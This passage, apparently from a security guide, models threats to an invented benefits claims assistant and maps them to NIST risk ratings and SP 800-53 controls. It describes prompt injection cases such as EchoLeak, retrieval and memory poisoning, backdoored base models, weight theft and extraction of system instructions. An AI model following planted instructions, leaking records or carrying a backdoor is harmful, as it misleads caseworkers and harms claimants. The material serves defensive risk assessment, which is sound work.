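Vassilev and colleagues list several attacks in which researchers placed instructions in text that a model reads. The instructions made models write false summaries, hide particular sources from their users, refuse to use some of their tools and waste time on pointless tasks before answering. The instructions can be in a part of the document that a human reader doesn't see. The person harmed is often the model's user, who doesn't know that the document contained anything unusual.

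Most of those results are proofs of concept, but EchoLeak affected a widely used commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions. It would then put internal information in a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

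Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers. It said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a weakness in a real product rather than of a successful crime. Prompt injection is not a conventional flaw, even though this case received a CVE identifier, because Microsoft's fix dealt with only one chain of steps and language models still cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

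The claims assistant has no tool for browsing the web, so an attacker could not directly reproduce EchoLeak's last step. False entries are a more obvious danger than leaks, but a leak is still possible because the assistant can look up other people's records. Hidden instructions might cause it to copy details from another case into the claimant's own record, which the claimant could then request from the agency.

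### Corrupted retrieval sources and memory

In the letter example, the attack arrives with the claim it affects. An attacker can also plant text somewhere the model will search later. Vassilev and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG, a laboratory attack in which researchers corrupted a collection of documents to control a model's answers to chosen questions. In another laboratory attack, Phantom, a single crafted document produced several kinds of harmful behaviour.

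A false statement about who qualifies for a benefit could mislead the model just as well as a planted instruction, and a filter that searches for commands would let it through. The attacker may have lost access long before anyone notices the effect. If the false text is in a page of benefit rules, it could affect many claimants who have no connection with the attacker.

Some systems also give a model memory, or notes that it keeps from one task to the next. MITRE added agent memory poisoning to ATLAS in September 2025. The claims assistant has no separate memory, but it writes case records and later retrieves them, which works in a similar way. A claimant could therefore plant text in those records without staff access.

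*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* refers to "real-world case studies" of these attacks in ATLAS. Two of them are the hijacking of a financial transaction through a corporate copilot and Morris II, a prompt that copies itself from one AI assistant to the next. Security researchers carried out both as demonstrations, so they belong with the demonstrated attacks in a threat model. Treating them as crimes would overstate the evidence of criminal use.

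### Theft and extraction

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its files. An intruder or dishonest administrator could do this with the same methods they would use on any database. For the claims assistant, the theft would expose whatever the fine-tuned weights have retained from the case notes.

Extraction is slower. The attacker sends the model many questions and works out something about it from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used this method on commercial language models in public service. They recovered one layer of the models' weights and measured their internal size, which is far less than a working copy.

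Attackers have had more success extracting text from models. In one set of experiments, a few fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden system instructions for some combinations of model and test data. Other researchers got certain models to reveal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. Extraction generally works better when the attacker already knows part of the answer, so a relative or former employer might learn more from the claims model than a stranger would.

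All these methods require the attacker to see the model's answers. Claimants can send text to the claims assistant but don't normally receive its summaries, so the most likely attacker is a member of staff or someone using a staff account. If the agency later gave claimants a chat window, this threat statement would have to include them as possible attackers, even though the model would be the same.

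### Compromise of a hosted vendor

Any of the attacks above can affect a vendor's model, including poisoned training data, replaced weights and changed system instructions, but the customer sees only the model's answers. The customer can usually cover all of these attacks with one threat statement, because its options are much the same for each. It can check the answers, limit what it sends to the model or stop using the service.

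There is little public evidence for this route, and the clearest example involves instructions rather than weights. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, without authorisation. Grok had begun to bring up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI did not name the person responsible. The case shows that one change at a vendor can reach every user at once. People noticed this change quickly because its effect was so strange, but one that altered dates in a small share of translated documents could go unnoticed for much longer.

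The translation vendor also holds whatever its customers send. For the claims assistant, that includes claimants' documents, which an intruder at the vendor could read without tampering with the model. This is a conventional data breach, and the agency should give it a separate statement because checking the translations would not prevent it.

### Which of these threats are new

A security architect could fairly object that much of this list consists of ordinary software threats under new names. Malicious code in a model file is malware in a download, copying weights is data theft, and an intruder at the translation company is a supplier breach. Existing threat models cover all three, provided that someone adds the model to the list of things worth stealing or altering. Vassilev and colleagues partly agree, saying that AI inherits many of the weaknesses of the software supply chain.

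They also compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. The attacks are similar, but developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has an equivalent defence for language models. An architect who lists prompt injection under "injection attacks, already handled" is relying on a defence that doesn't exist.

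Poisoning training data is similar to tampering with a database, but harder to fix. Staff can correct a false row in a database and the problem ends. If they correct a false case note after a model has been fine-tuned on it, the model still behaves as if the note were true, and the agency may have to retrain it. Most existing threat models also leave out altered weights, because the harmful part of the file isn't code. They leave out extraction too, in which an authorised user asks permitted questions and gradually obtains something the agency never meant to release.

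Corrupted retrieval lies between the old threats and the new ones. As with a false database entry, deleting the false text stops it from misleading the model again. But a conventional threat model for case records would cover who can change a payment or a bank account, and might omit free-text comments, because no software acted on comments until the agency installed a model that reads them.

So the agency should extend its existing threat model. Cunningham and Dotter similarly call traditional models essential but unable to capture every route into an AI system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for those around them. Suppose an intruder steals an editor's password and inserts a false rule into the benefits guidance, and the claims assistant then applies that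 rule to new claims. The team would need both catalogues to describe the whole attack, because the password theft belongs in ATT&CK and the false rule in ATLAS.

### Six threat statements for the claims assistant

The table gives one statement for each route into the invented system. A full threat model would have more, including one for altered weights in the downloaded base model and one for a breach of the documents held by the translation vendor.

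Looking for steps that several attacks share can also help. MITRE (2026) did this when it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE matched the attacks to ATLAS techniques, mapped the order of the steps and identified chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. Four of the six attacks in the table, those through case notes, claims, earlier records and translations, depend on staff acting on what the assistant writes. A check at that point could limit the harm from these four, even if the agency never discovered how the attacker got in.

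| Route | Who acts | Access needed | Component reached | What changes | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | An outsider who publishes a model under a name close to the real developer's | A member of staff downloads and opens the file | The server that loads the model | The file runs the attacker's code | The attacker reads or alters case records |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A caseworker working with a dishonest claimant | Permission to edit case notes before fine-tuning, and a later claim containing the trigger | The 40,000 case notes, and through them the weights | The model learns to send claims containing a certain phrase to the wrong team | Those claims miss the proper checks, and the agency pays some that it should refuse |
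| Prompt injection | A claimant | The ordinary claim form | The model's input | The model follows hidden instructions and leaves a disqualifying fact out of its summary | A caseworker approves a claim that the agency should refuse |
| Corrupted retrieval source | A claimant who wants to influence later decisions | An earlier claim that put false text into a summary | The case records that the assistant retrieves | The assistant repeats the false text as though it were an official finding | Wrong decisions continue after staff have closed the first claim |
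| Theft of the model | An administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account | Permission to read the stored model files | The fine-tuned weights | Nothing in the system changes, but a copy leaves the agency | The thief may extract details from people's case notes |
| Compromised vendor | An intruder at the translation company | Control of the vendor's model or its instructions | The translated text that enters the assistant | Translations contain false facts or added instructions | Claimants whose documents need translation receive wrong decisions |

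## Rating the likelihood and impact of a compromised model

Federal agencies rate risk at two points. They first categorise the whole system by the worst harm that a security failure could cause, ignoring how likely the failure is. Later they rate each threat statement by combining its likelihood with its impact. Categorisation needs only modest adjustment for a model. Rating likelihood is much harder, because nobody has good data on how often attackers compromise models.

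### Categorising a system that contains a model

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, sets the rules for categorisation. A system gets separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set at the highest rating among its types of information (the high-water mark). An owner can mark confidentiality "not applicable" for public information, but a whole system always rates at least low because its own workings need some protection.

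The definitions are specific enough to settle some disagreements about ratings. A moderate impact could mean that the organisation still does its main job but much less effectively, or that people suffer significant harm short of life-threatening injury. A high impact could mean that it can't do one of its main jobs at all, or that people die. If the claims assistant, the invented benefits system, stopped working, caseworkers could still process claims slowly, so the impact of losing availability is moderate. A wrongly refused claim, which is a failure of integrity, would usually do moderate harm, but the rating would be high if the benefit paid for treatment that kept someone alive. The example assumes that the agency pays no such benefit.

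FIPS 199 has no category for a model. In a footnote, NIST accepts that running programs also need protection, but assumes for simplicity that the ratings of a system's information will cover them. This assumption fits weights poorly because they work like a program and may also contain information. The agency should list the fine-tuned weights as a separate information type, and it can raise a rating that looks too low. In one of NIST's examples, managers at a power plant raise confidentiality from low to moderate because an intruder could learn how the control system works.

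DoD recommends that teams review an AI system's outputs at least at every reauthorisation, to see whether the system now holds new types of information or needs a different rating. The authorising official decides whether to change the rating. The claims assistant's summaries should get this review because a summary that combines medical and financial details from several records may be more sensitive than any single record.

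### Whether the weights are as sensitive as the training data

Kressel and colleagues' rule is that a model changed by sensitive information needs protection matching that information. The claims assistant's weights would therefore get the same confidentiality rating as the 40,000 case notes. NIST already applies similar reasoning to password files and encryption keys, which must have protection that matches the most sensitive user information in the system.

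It seems right to give theft of the weights the same starting rating as theft of the notes, and to lower it only on evidence about this particular model. Someone who steals the notes has all 40,000 of them, while someone who steals the weights has to extract fragments, some of them wrong. But the thief can query a stolen copy indefinitely, with no logs or limits, and the agency can't get it back if a better extraction method appears next year.

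The rule also affects where the model can be copied. Kressel and colleagues point out that software teams normally move code and data from less secure development environments to more secure production ones, and that sensitive information should not flow the other way. If a developer copied the fine-tuned model from production to a test server to investigate a fault, the copy would include whatever the weights retained from the case notes, so the test server would need the same protection as production.

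This argument applies only to confidentiality. The base model contains none of the agency's secrets, but an attacker who altered it before fine-tuning could affect every claim, so the owner has to rate the integrity of the weights by what the model does.

### How far a compromised model could reach

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends rating a deployment instead of a base model. A deployment here includes the model, the text the system assembles for it, its data sources, its tools, its authority and the people who oversee it.

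For the claims assistant, the assessor should start with the service account's permissions. If the account can write to any case record, one hostile letter could change the records of people who have no connection with the sender. The assessor should base the rating on these permissions rather than on the system instructions, because the attacker's text may override any instruction to edit only the current claimant's record.

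The rating also depends on what people do with the output. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) rates impact partly by whether the consequences are reversible, and separately considers how far a person can intervene or correct the model. The framework addresses mistakes in engineering work, but both tests are also useful for a compromised model. A team that receives the wrong claim can send it back, but the agency may never recover a wrong payment. A caseworker can spot that a summary omits something only by opening the claimant's letter, so the agency should measure how often caseworkers open the originals before it counts human review as a safeguard.

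NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) warns that the worst case for a single event may understate the harm when the same risk materialises repeatedly. One misrouted claim does limited harm, but a backdoor might misroute hundreds before anyone noticed, so the assessor should rate the combined harm.

### How NIST combines likelihood and impact

SP 800-30 assesses likelihood in three steps. The assessor first estimates how likely an attacker is to start the attack, based on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. The assessor then estimates how likely the attack is to do harm once started, and uses a table to combine the two estimates into an overall likelihood. A second table combines the overall likelihood with the impact to give the risk. All ratings use five levels, from Very Low to Very High, and should refer to a stated period, such as a year.

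Each level also covers a range on a scale from 0 to 100. Very Low covers 0–4, Low 5–20, Moderate 21–79, High 80–95 and Very High 96–100. NIST says these numbers are scores based on evidence and judgement, not statistical probabilities. An agency that treats them as percentages, as in the examples below, should record that choice. NIST lets organisations use other scales and formulas, provided they explain them.

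### A worked entry for prompt injection

Suppose the claims assistant receives 10 documents containing hidden instructions each year, and each document has a 5% chance of making the model do what the attacker wants. Both figures are invented. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 a year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

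The 40% figure holds only if the documents succeed or fail independently. If all ten contained the same text copied from a web forum, they might well succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes would still be 0.5, but the chance of at least one would fall to 5%, and a success would bring ten bad cases at once. The chance of at least one success also depends on the success rate of each document. For ten independent documents, it is about 10% at a rate of 1% and about 89% at a rate of 20%. The agency can measure this rate by testing the assistant, but it can only guess at the number of hostile documents, because its logs contain only the ones it caught.

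With NIST's tables, the rating depends on what the assessor counts as the event. Ten attempts a year make an attack almost certain to start, so the likelihood of one starting rates Very High. If the event is a single document, the 5% chance of harm rates Low and the overall likelihood is Moderate. If the event is a year's worth of documents, the 40% chance of harm rates Moderate and the overall likelihood is High. With a moderate impact, the risk is Moderate in both cases. With a high impact, the same facts give a Moderate risk for the single document and a High risk for the year. The assessor should therefore state in the entry which event it describes.

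### A worked entry for a backdoored base model

The second entry concerns the open-weight model that the agency downloaded. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the annual probability that the model contains a backdoor that someone uses against the agency is between 0.1% and 2%, and that the loss would be $5 million. The expected annual loss is then between $5,000 (0.001 × $5 million) and $100,000 (0.02 × $5 million). This twentyfold range comes entirely from the probability, which nobody knows. Laboratory work shows that such backdoors are possible, but it can't show how many published models have one.

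Experience won't narrow the range soon. An agency whose true risk was 2% a year would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss, and at 0.1% the chance would be 99%. Ten years without a loss would therefore be very weak evidence about which figure was right, even if the agency were sure it would have noticed an attack.

### Three ways to handle the unknown

**Qualitative scales.** Many agencies would rate the likelihood as Very Low. NIST suggests that qualitative ratings can suit an early assessment, when information about threats is vague and uncertain. It also notes that they help assessors explain risks to decision-makers. A qualitative rating also avoids implying precision that the assessor doesn't have.

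Likelihoods of 0.1% and 2% both fall in the Very Low band, so the rating hides the twentyfold difference between them. In NIST's table, a Very Low likelihood produces a risk of Low at most, even if the impact is Very High. A severe but rare compromise would therefore rank near the bottom of the risk register, where few people would look at it.

Scales that use ease of attack instead of probability have a similar problem. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. It gives a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights, and 5 to easy ones, such as direct prompt injection. Poisoned weights with catastrophic results would therefore score 5, the same as a prompt injection that slightly lowers the quality of an answer, though few security staff would consider the two equally urgent.

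**Ranges with sensitivity analysis.** The agency can instead keep the range and check whether any decision depends on it. Suppose a control would remove the backdoor risk. If it cost $2,000 a year, it would be worth buying even at the lowest probability in the range, and if it cost $200,000, it would not be worth buying even at the highest. If it cost $50,000, it would break even at a probability of 1%, because 1% of $5 million is $50,000. The official then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 1%, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

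This method fails when the ends of the range are guesses. One assessor chose 0.1% and 2%, but another might have chosen 0.01% and 10%. NIST warns that subjective judgements buried inside a calculation make it much less rigorous. An average also hides the size of a bad year, since an agency with an expected loss of $50,000 will lose either nothing or $5 million.

**Assuming compromise.** The assessor can also assume that an attacker already controls the model and rate only the consequences. This is equivalent to a Very High likelihood, which makes the risk equal to the impact in NIST's table, so the method needs no new scale. It is useful mainly because it directs attention to things the agency can find out and change, such as what the service account can do and who checks the output.

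*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses a similar method to judge the reliability of AI benchmarks. It adapts NIST's approach and starts every possible failure at a likelihood of 1.0. Benchmark authors can then lower the score by showing what they have done to address the failure.

Without that second step, assuming compromise gives no credit for prevention. Checking the base model's signature, for example, wouldn't change the rating, because the method assumes the attack succeeded. The method also can't rank two threats with the same consequences, so the agency might spend as much on defending against a rare attack as a common one. Giving credit for prevention solves this, but then somebody has to estimate how much each measure lowers the likelihood, which brings back the original problem.

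An agency can use more than one of these methods. When it decides what a model may do, it is best to assume the model is compromised, because that decision shouldn't depend on a guess about attackers. Ranges are better for deciding whether to pay for a particular control. A qualitative rating is a reasonable label for the register if the entry also includes the range the rating is based on.

### How well anyone has validated the numbers

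Supporters of quantification argue that a number can be useful even if it is not yet accurate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that numbers make it easier to find where assessors disagree. Two assessors who both rate a risk "Low" may have very different probabilities in mind without realising it. Supporters also point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment over time. The comparison is limited because past frequencies are a weaker guide to attacks than to equipment failures. NIST notes that attackers change their timing, target or method in response to defences.

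The most detailed recent attempt has the same structure as the two entries above, but it concerns criminals who use AI to attack ordinary systems, not attacks on models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, which multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on the scenario in one of these models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for all nine. The researchers then drew repeated random samples from the estimates to produce a distribution of annual losses.

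The experts' estimates of probabilities varied much less than their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers. This suggests that the figure of 10 hostile documents in the prompt injection entry may be less reliable than the 5% success rate. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the language models did, sometimes more than ten times larger. In two other scenarios, the calculated risk fell when attackers used current AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by excluding rare, very expensive outcomes.

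Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They explain that better data is scarce because attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to turn an AI model's results on hacking tasks into probabilities. They found the method promising but in need of improvement.

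Work on attacks against AI systems themselves relies even more on judgement. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) applies SP 800-30 to the protocols AI agents use to communicate. It states that its ratings are not based on incident data, because organisations have deployed few of these protocols publicly.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to score software flaws. They modelled a healthcare assistant and mapped the steps an attacker would need for each goal. For prompt injection, the attacker must first control what reaches the model. They scored five ways to do this from 2.07 to 3.89, where a higher score means an easier attack. Because the attacker can choose any of the five, this stage takes the score of the easiest, 3.89. The injection itself also scored 3.89.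 When an attack has two stages in sequence, the harder one sets the score, so the whole path scored 3.89. Adding the impact gave 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS labels "High".

This approach is good at showing where a control will help. Protecting users' computers lowers the easiest route's score from 3.89 to 2.22, but two other routes still score 2.84, so the attacker would switch to one of those. The scores call for caution because Nagaraja and Bahsi took them from published flaws they considered representative, or from stated assumptions where no suitable flaw existed. They measure how easy an attack would be and don't measure how many people will try it. For the claims assistant, the first stage would barely slow anyone down, because the agency invites the public to send it documents.

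### Removing write access

Suppose the agency removes the claims assistant's permission to write to case records, so a caseworker has to approve and save each summary. The same 10 hostile documents arrive each year and fool the model just as often, but a successful one can no longer alter other people's records. The damage is limited to the sender's own claim, so the impact falls from Moderate to Low.

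The table applies this change to the invented entries and treats a year's worth of documents as the event for prompt injection. The backdoor's rating assumes that caseworkers also check the routing advice before acting on it. Otherwise, the model could still misroute many claims through its advice alone, and the impact would stay Moderate.

| Entry | Overall likelihood | Risk with write access (impact Moderate) | Risk without write access (impact Low) |
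|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | High | Moderate | Low |
| Backdoored base model, likelihood estimated | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |
| Backdoored base model, compromise assumed | Very High | Moderate | Low |

When the assessor estimates the likelihood of a backdoor, the rating starts at the bottom of the scale, so removing write access can't lower it and seems to achieve nothing. The benefit appears only when the assessor assumes the model is compromised.

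If removing write access cut the loss from a backdoor from $5 million to a hypothetical $1 million, the expected loss would fall from between $5,000 and $100,000 a year to between $1,000 and $20,000. The high estimate would still be 20 times the low one, but the agency would have removed 80% of the expected loss whatever the true probability is.

The agency would have to pay for about two extra members of staff to make this change. If a caseworker took 30 seconds to approve and save a summary, another invented figure, 2,000 claims a day would take almost 17 hours. Caseworkers would also have to read the summaries properly. If they approved every summary without looking, they would put the attacker's text into the sender's record just as reliably as the assistant did.

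## Choosing controls and describing them in the security plan

Federal system owners choose their controls from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. The letters in a control's number show its family, so AC-6 belongs to access control and SI-7 to system and information integrity. A number in brackets, as in SI-4(2), marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, SI-10 requires checks on inputs, and the organisation lists which ones. Each control has a discussion that explains it but adds no requirements.

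The claims assistant, the invented benefits system, is rated moderate, so its owner starts from the moderate baseline. The owner then has to work out what each control requires of a model and which controls to add from outside the baseline.

### Three mappings from AI threats to controls

Kressel and colleagues list 100 controls that belong in the security plan of a system that uses AI, and mark which of four elements (environment, platform, model and data) each one applies to. Most of the 100 are already in the moderate baseline, but at least 20 aren't. One of these is SI-20, under which an organisation plants marked data in a system so that it can recognise a stolen copy. A separate table matches controls to threats, but some of its entries are sparse. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues list only SR-3, on supply chain processes, though in the accompanying text they also recommend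 limiting access to models and testing them continually.

DoD arranges its tables by stage: design, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. Each stage has one column for the infrastructure and another for the model. Some of the controls marked for the model make little sense if taken literally. AC-7, for example, limits failed logins, but a file of weights has no login. The guide allows a model to inherit controls from its infrastructure, so the model team could presumably meet AC-7 by pointing to the server's login.

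NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that estimate outcomes, such as when a machine will fail. An overlay is a document that adjusts a baseline for a particular technology or use. The outline contains eleven sample entries and names 48 more controls that NIST might include.

The table compares how the three documents treat the controls that matter most for the claims assistant.

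| Control | Kressel and colleagues: elements | DoD: columns and stages | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | All four | Infrastructure and model; development, deployment | Sample entry |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Platform, model, data | Infrastructure and model; development, deployment | Sample entry |
| CM-3, change control | Environment, platform | Infrastructure and model; development only | Proposed |
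| SI-4, system monitoring | All four | Infrastructure and model; development, deployment | Proposed, with a sample entry for SI-4(2) |
| SI-7, integrity checks | All four | Infrastructure and model; development only | Proposed |
| SI-10, input validation | Platform, model, data | Infrastructure and model; deployment only | Proposed |
| SI-15, output filtering | Not listed | Infrastructure and model; development, deployment | Proposed |
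| SR-4, provenance | All four | Model only; design only | Proposed |

An owner who relied on one mapping could miss important controls. DoD describes its tables as a starting point. Its table for deployment and use omits integrity checks and change control, though the guide's text does call for strong configuration management at that stage. Someone who read only that table might never check the weights of a system in service. Kressel and colleagues leave out output filtering and don't apply change control to models.

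The owner should therefore begin with the threat statements and use the mappings to catch omissions. For each statement, the owner can ask what would stop the attack and what would limit the harm if it succeeded. In the case of the caseworker who alters case notes before fine-tuning, CM-5 might stop the attack by restricting who can make changes. If it didn't, output filtering would do little, because the wrong team's name looks as valid as the right one's. The agency would have to rely on testing before release and on staff who check the routing advice.

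The security plan records any control the owner adds to or removes from the baseline. SI-15 and SR-4 are outside the moderate baseline, so the agency has to add them.

### Whether AI needs new controls

Five of the eleven sample entries in the NIST outline concern controls already in the moderate baseline: AC-6, CM-2, CM-4 (impact analyses), RA-5 (vulnerability scanning) and SI-4(2) (automated analysis in real time). The other six are enhancements that are in the catalogue but not in the baseline. They cover threat modelling by developers, quality metrics, reuse of threat information, detection of denial-of-service attacks, prevention of data theft and detection of unauthorised commands.

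All eleven entries add to a control's discussion without changing the control's text. Only RA-5 also fills in a blank, for how often to scan. NIST suggests scanning when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. To follow this, an agency that scans monthly would have to add a scan after each fine-tuning run.

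These entries support the view that securing AI mostly requires applying existing controls in new ways. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* takes this view and says that organisations can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those they need for any software. The entry for AC-6, for example, applies least privilege to services and AI agents as well as people, and suggests separate, unshared identities for training pipelines and for the services that run models. The entry for CM-2 extends the configuration record to model architectures and data pipelines. An agency could include all of this in its security plan under the existing control text, and it already has assessors who know these controls.

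The same count also supports the case for new controls. Because the discussion adds no requirements, an agency could ignore everything NIST has added and still comply with AC-6 as written. Existing controls can also rest on old assumptions. The entry for SI-3(8) recommends checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may work for readings from a machine's sensors, but it wouldn't work for the claims assistant, because an ordinary sentence in a claimant's letter can act as an instruction. NIST has left open whether new controls are needed by inviting reviewers to propose ones that the catalogue lacks.

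Eleven entries can't settle the matter, especially as NIST calls them illustrative and none was written for generative models. Existing controls seem broad enough to cover weights, system instructions and service accounts if the agency names these items in its plan. Prompt injection is harder to cover because nobody knows how to build a reliable check for it, and neither rewording SI-10 nor adding a new control would change that. But a new control could at least require agencies to design their systems assuming that the check will sometimes fail.

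### The status of the overlay project

NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025. It plans to write overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, and says that organisations will not have to use them. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal 2026, but the January outline moved the target for the first two volumes, on method and on predictive AI, to the third quarter of that year (April to June). NIST expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

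On 20 October 2026 the project changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The new name follows the 29 September executive order on terminology. NIST has not changed documents it had already issued, so the outline keeps its old title. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft on 2 December 2026, five months after the target.

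The claims assistant would need the volumes on generative AI and agents, because it writes text and uses tools. In the meantime, its owner can still learn from the outline, because one of the outline's two example systems screens job applications and, like the claims assistant, processes documents from the public. Each sample entry cites attack numbers from the 2025 catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. In November 2026 NIST published a draft of a 2026 edition under the same title, so a security plan that copies these numbers should cite the edition they come from.

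### Permissions: AC-6

The examples from here on contrast weak and adequate security plan statements for the invented claims assistant.

A weak statement for AC-6 might be: "The claims assistant follows the principle of least privilege and uses role-based access control." The agency could write this even if the assistant's account could change every case record. An assessor also has nothing to test, because the statement doesn't identify any request the system should refuse.

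An adequate description would be: "The claims assistant has its own service account, which no person or other program uses. While the assistant handles a claim, the case-record system lets this account read that claimant's records and write to the draft summary for that claim. The system refuses and logs every other request. Only two named administrators can replace the model's weights." An assessor can test this description by using the account to request another person's record and seeing whether the request fails.

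### Weights and instructions as configuration: CM-2 and CM-3

CM-2 requires an up-to-date record of the approved configuration. The statement "The agency maintains an approved configuration for all servers and software" is weak because it omits most of what determines the assistant's behaviour. A better statement would be: "The approved configuration includes the hash of every weights, tokeniser and settings file, the current system instructions, the retrieval sources, and the tools with their permissions. The deployment program rejects any release that does not match this record."

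CM-3 governs changes to that configuration. If the plan reads only "the change board reviews significant changes", staff may decide that rewording one system instruction isn't significant. NIST warns under CM-4 that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The Grok incident of 2025 began with an unauthorised edit to the chatbot's instructions.

An adequate statement would read, "Every change to the approved configuration, including any rewording of the system instructions, needs approval from a reviewer who did not write it. Before release, staff run the behaviour check, which compares the model's accuracy on labelled cases with its accuracy at authorisation. They keep the previous version so that they can restore it. If the translation vendor announces a new model, staff repeat the check on translated claims." These steps will slow small corrections, so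 the agency may want a faster route for urgent ones that still requires a second reviewer.

### File integrity: SI-7

The statement "Integrity software scans system files every night" may describe software that checks only the operating system and not the model's weights. Even if the scan covers the weights, an intruder could replace them just after it finishes and restart the server, and the altered model could process a full day's 2,000 claims before the next scan.

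It is better to check the files whenever the server loads them: "Each time the server loads the model, the loading program hashes the weights, tokeniser and settings files. It compares the results with a signed list that is stored on another system and that the server cannot change. If any hash differs, the server does not load the model, the security team receives an alert and caseworkers process claims by hand." The list must be on another system because an intruder who could edit both the files and the list would pass the check. The last sentence corresponds to SI-7(5), automated response to integrity violations, which is also on NIST's list of proposed controls.

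### Inputs and outputs: SI-10 and SI-15

The worst SI-10 statements promise too much, for example, "The system validates all input and blocks prompt injection." Kressel and colleagues point out that a prompt may exploit a flaw in the model without appearing malicious. The NIST outline proposes SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The agency has to accept claims from the public, so it can apply only the format restriction to them.

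An honest statement would read, "The upload service accepts only listed file types and removes active content such as scripts. It compares the text stored in each file with the text visible on the page. If they differ, a caseworker reads the document before the model does. The system labels claims, translations and retrieved records as untrusted text. These measures will miss some prompt injections, so AC-6 limits what a successful one can do." The comparison should catch instructions in white text but would miss instructions visible on the page.

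SI-15 requires an organisation to check that a program's output matches the expected content. This is difficult for a summary, which has no single correct wording. A control described as "The system filters output for inappropriate content" would catch abusive language but let a polite, false summary through.

The agency can still check the parts of the model's output that have a fixed form: "Ordinary code rejects routing advice that does not name an existing team, and any summary that contains a web address or another claimant's reference number. Every finding in a summary must cite a page of the claim, and the code confirms that the page exists. Claims whose output fails a check go to a caseworker." These checks could stop some leaks, but they can't detect when a summary leaves out a fact, as in the prompt injection threat statement. The plan should therefore specify who reads the original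 letters and when.

### Provenance: SR-4

In a security plan, the statement "The agency obtained the model from a reputable developer" would not help staff trace a bad dataset. The inventory already contains most of the information for a better statement: "The inventory records the base model's release, the signer whose signature staff verified, and the source and editors of each of the 40,000 case notes. The developer's training data is unknown, as are the translation model's version and training data. The risk assessment covers both gaps."

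If the statement left out these gaps, the authorising official might assume that the agency knew everything about both models. DoD marks SR-4 only for the design stage, but the agency should update the record whenever it fine-tunes the model again.

### Monitoring: SI-4

A security plan might say, "The security operations centre monitors the claims assistant around the clock." That could be true even if the team watched only network traffic and never saw what the model did. A more useful statement would be: "For each claim, the system logs the versions of the model and its instructions, the documents it retrieved, every tool request and its result, and the final output. Security staff receive an alert when the case-record system refuses a request." The monitoring strategy would set the other alert thresholds.

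Refused requests are a valuable signal because the assistant has no legitimate reason to ask for another claimant's records. A refused request could still come from an ordinary mistake by the model, so staff need the rest of the log to investigate. The log will contain claimants' personal details, so it needs the same protection as the case records.

### Why permissions help when the model cannot be trusted

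Suppose an attacker has full control of the claims model's output. If the attack came through poisoned case notes, the file checks will pass, because the agency computed its hashes after training. If it came through a letter, the input checks have already missed it. The attacker can word a false summary to pass the output checks, and monitoring may reveal the problem only after the harm is done.

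The account's permissions still apply, because the case-record system checks each request against them regardless of what the model has read or learned. If the account can write only to the current claim, a hostile letter can't make the model change anyone else's record.

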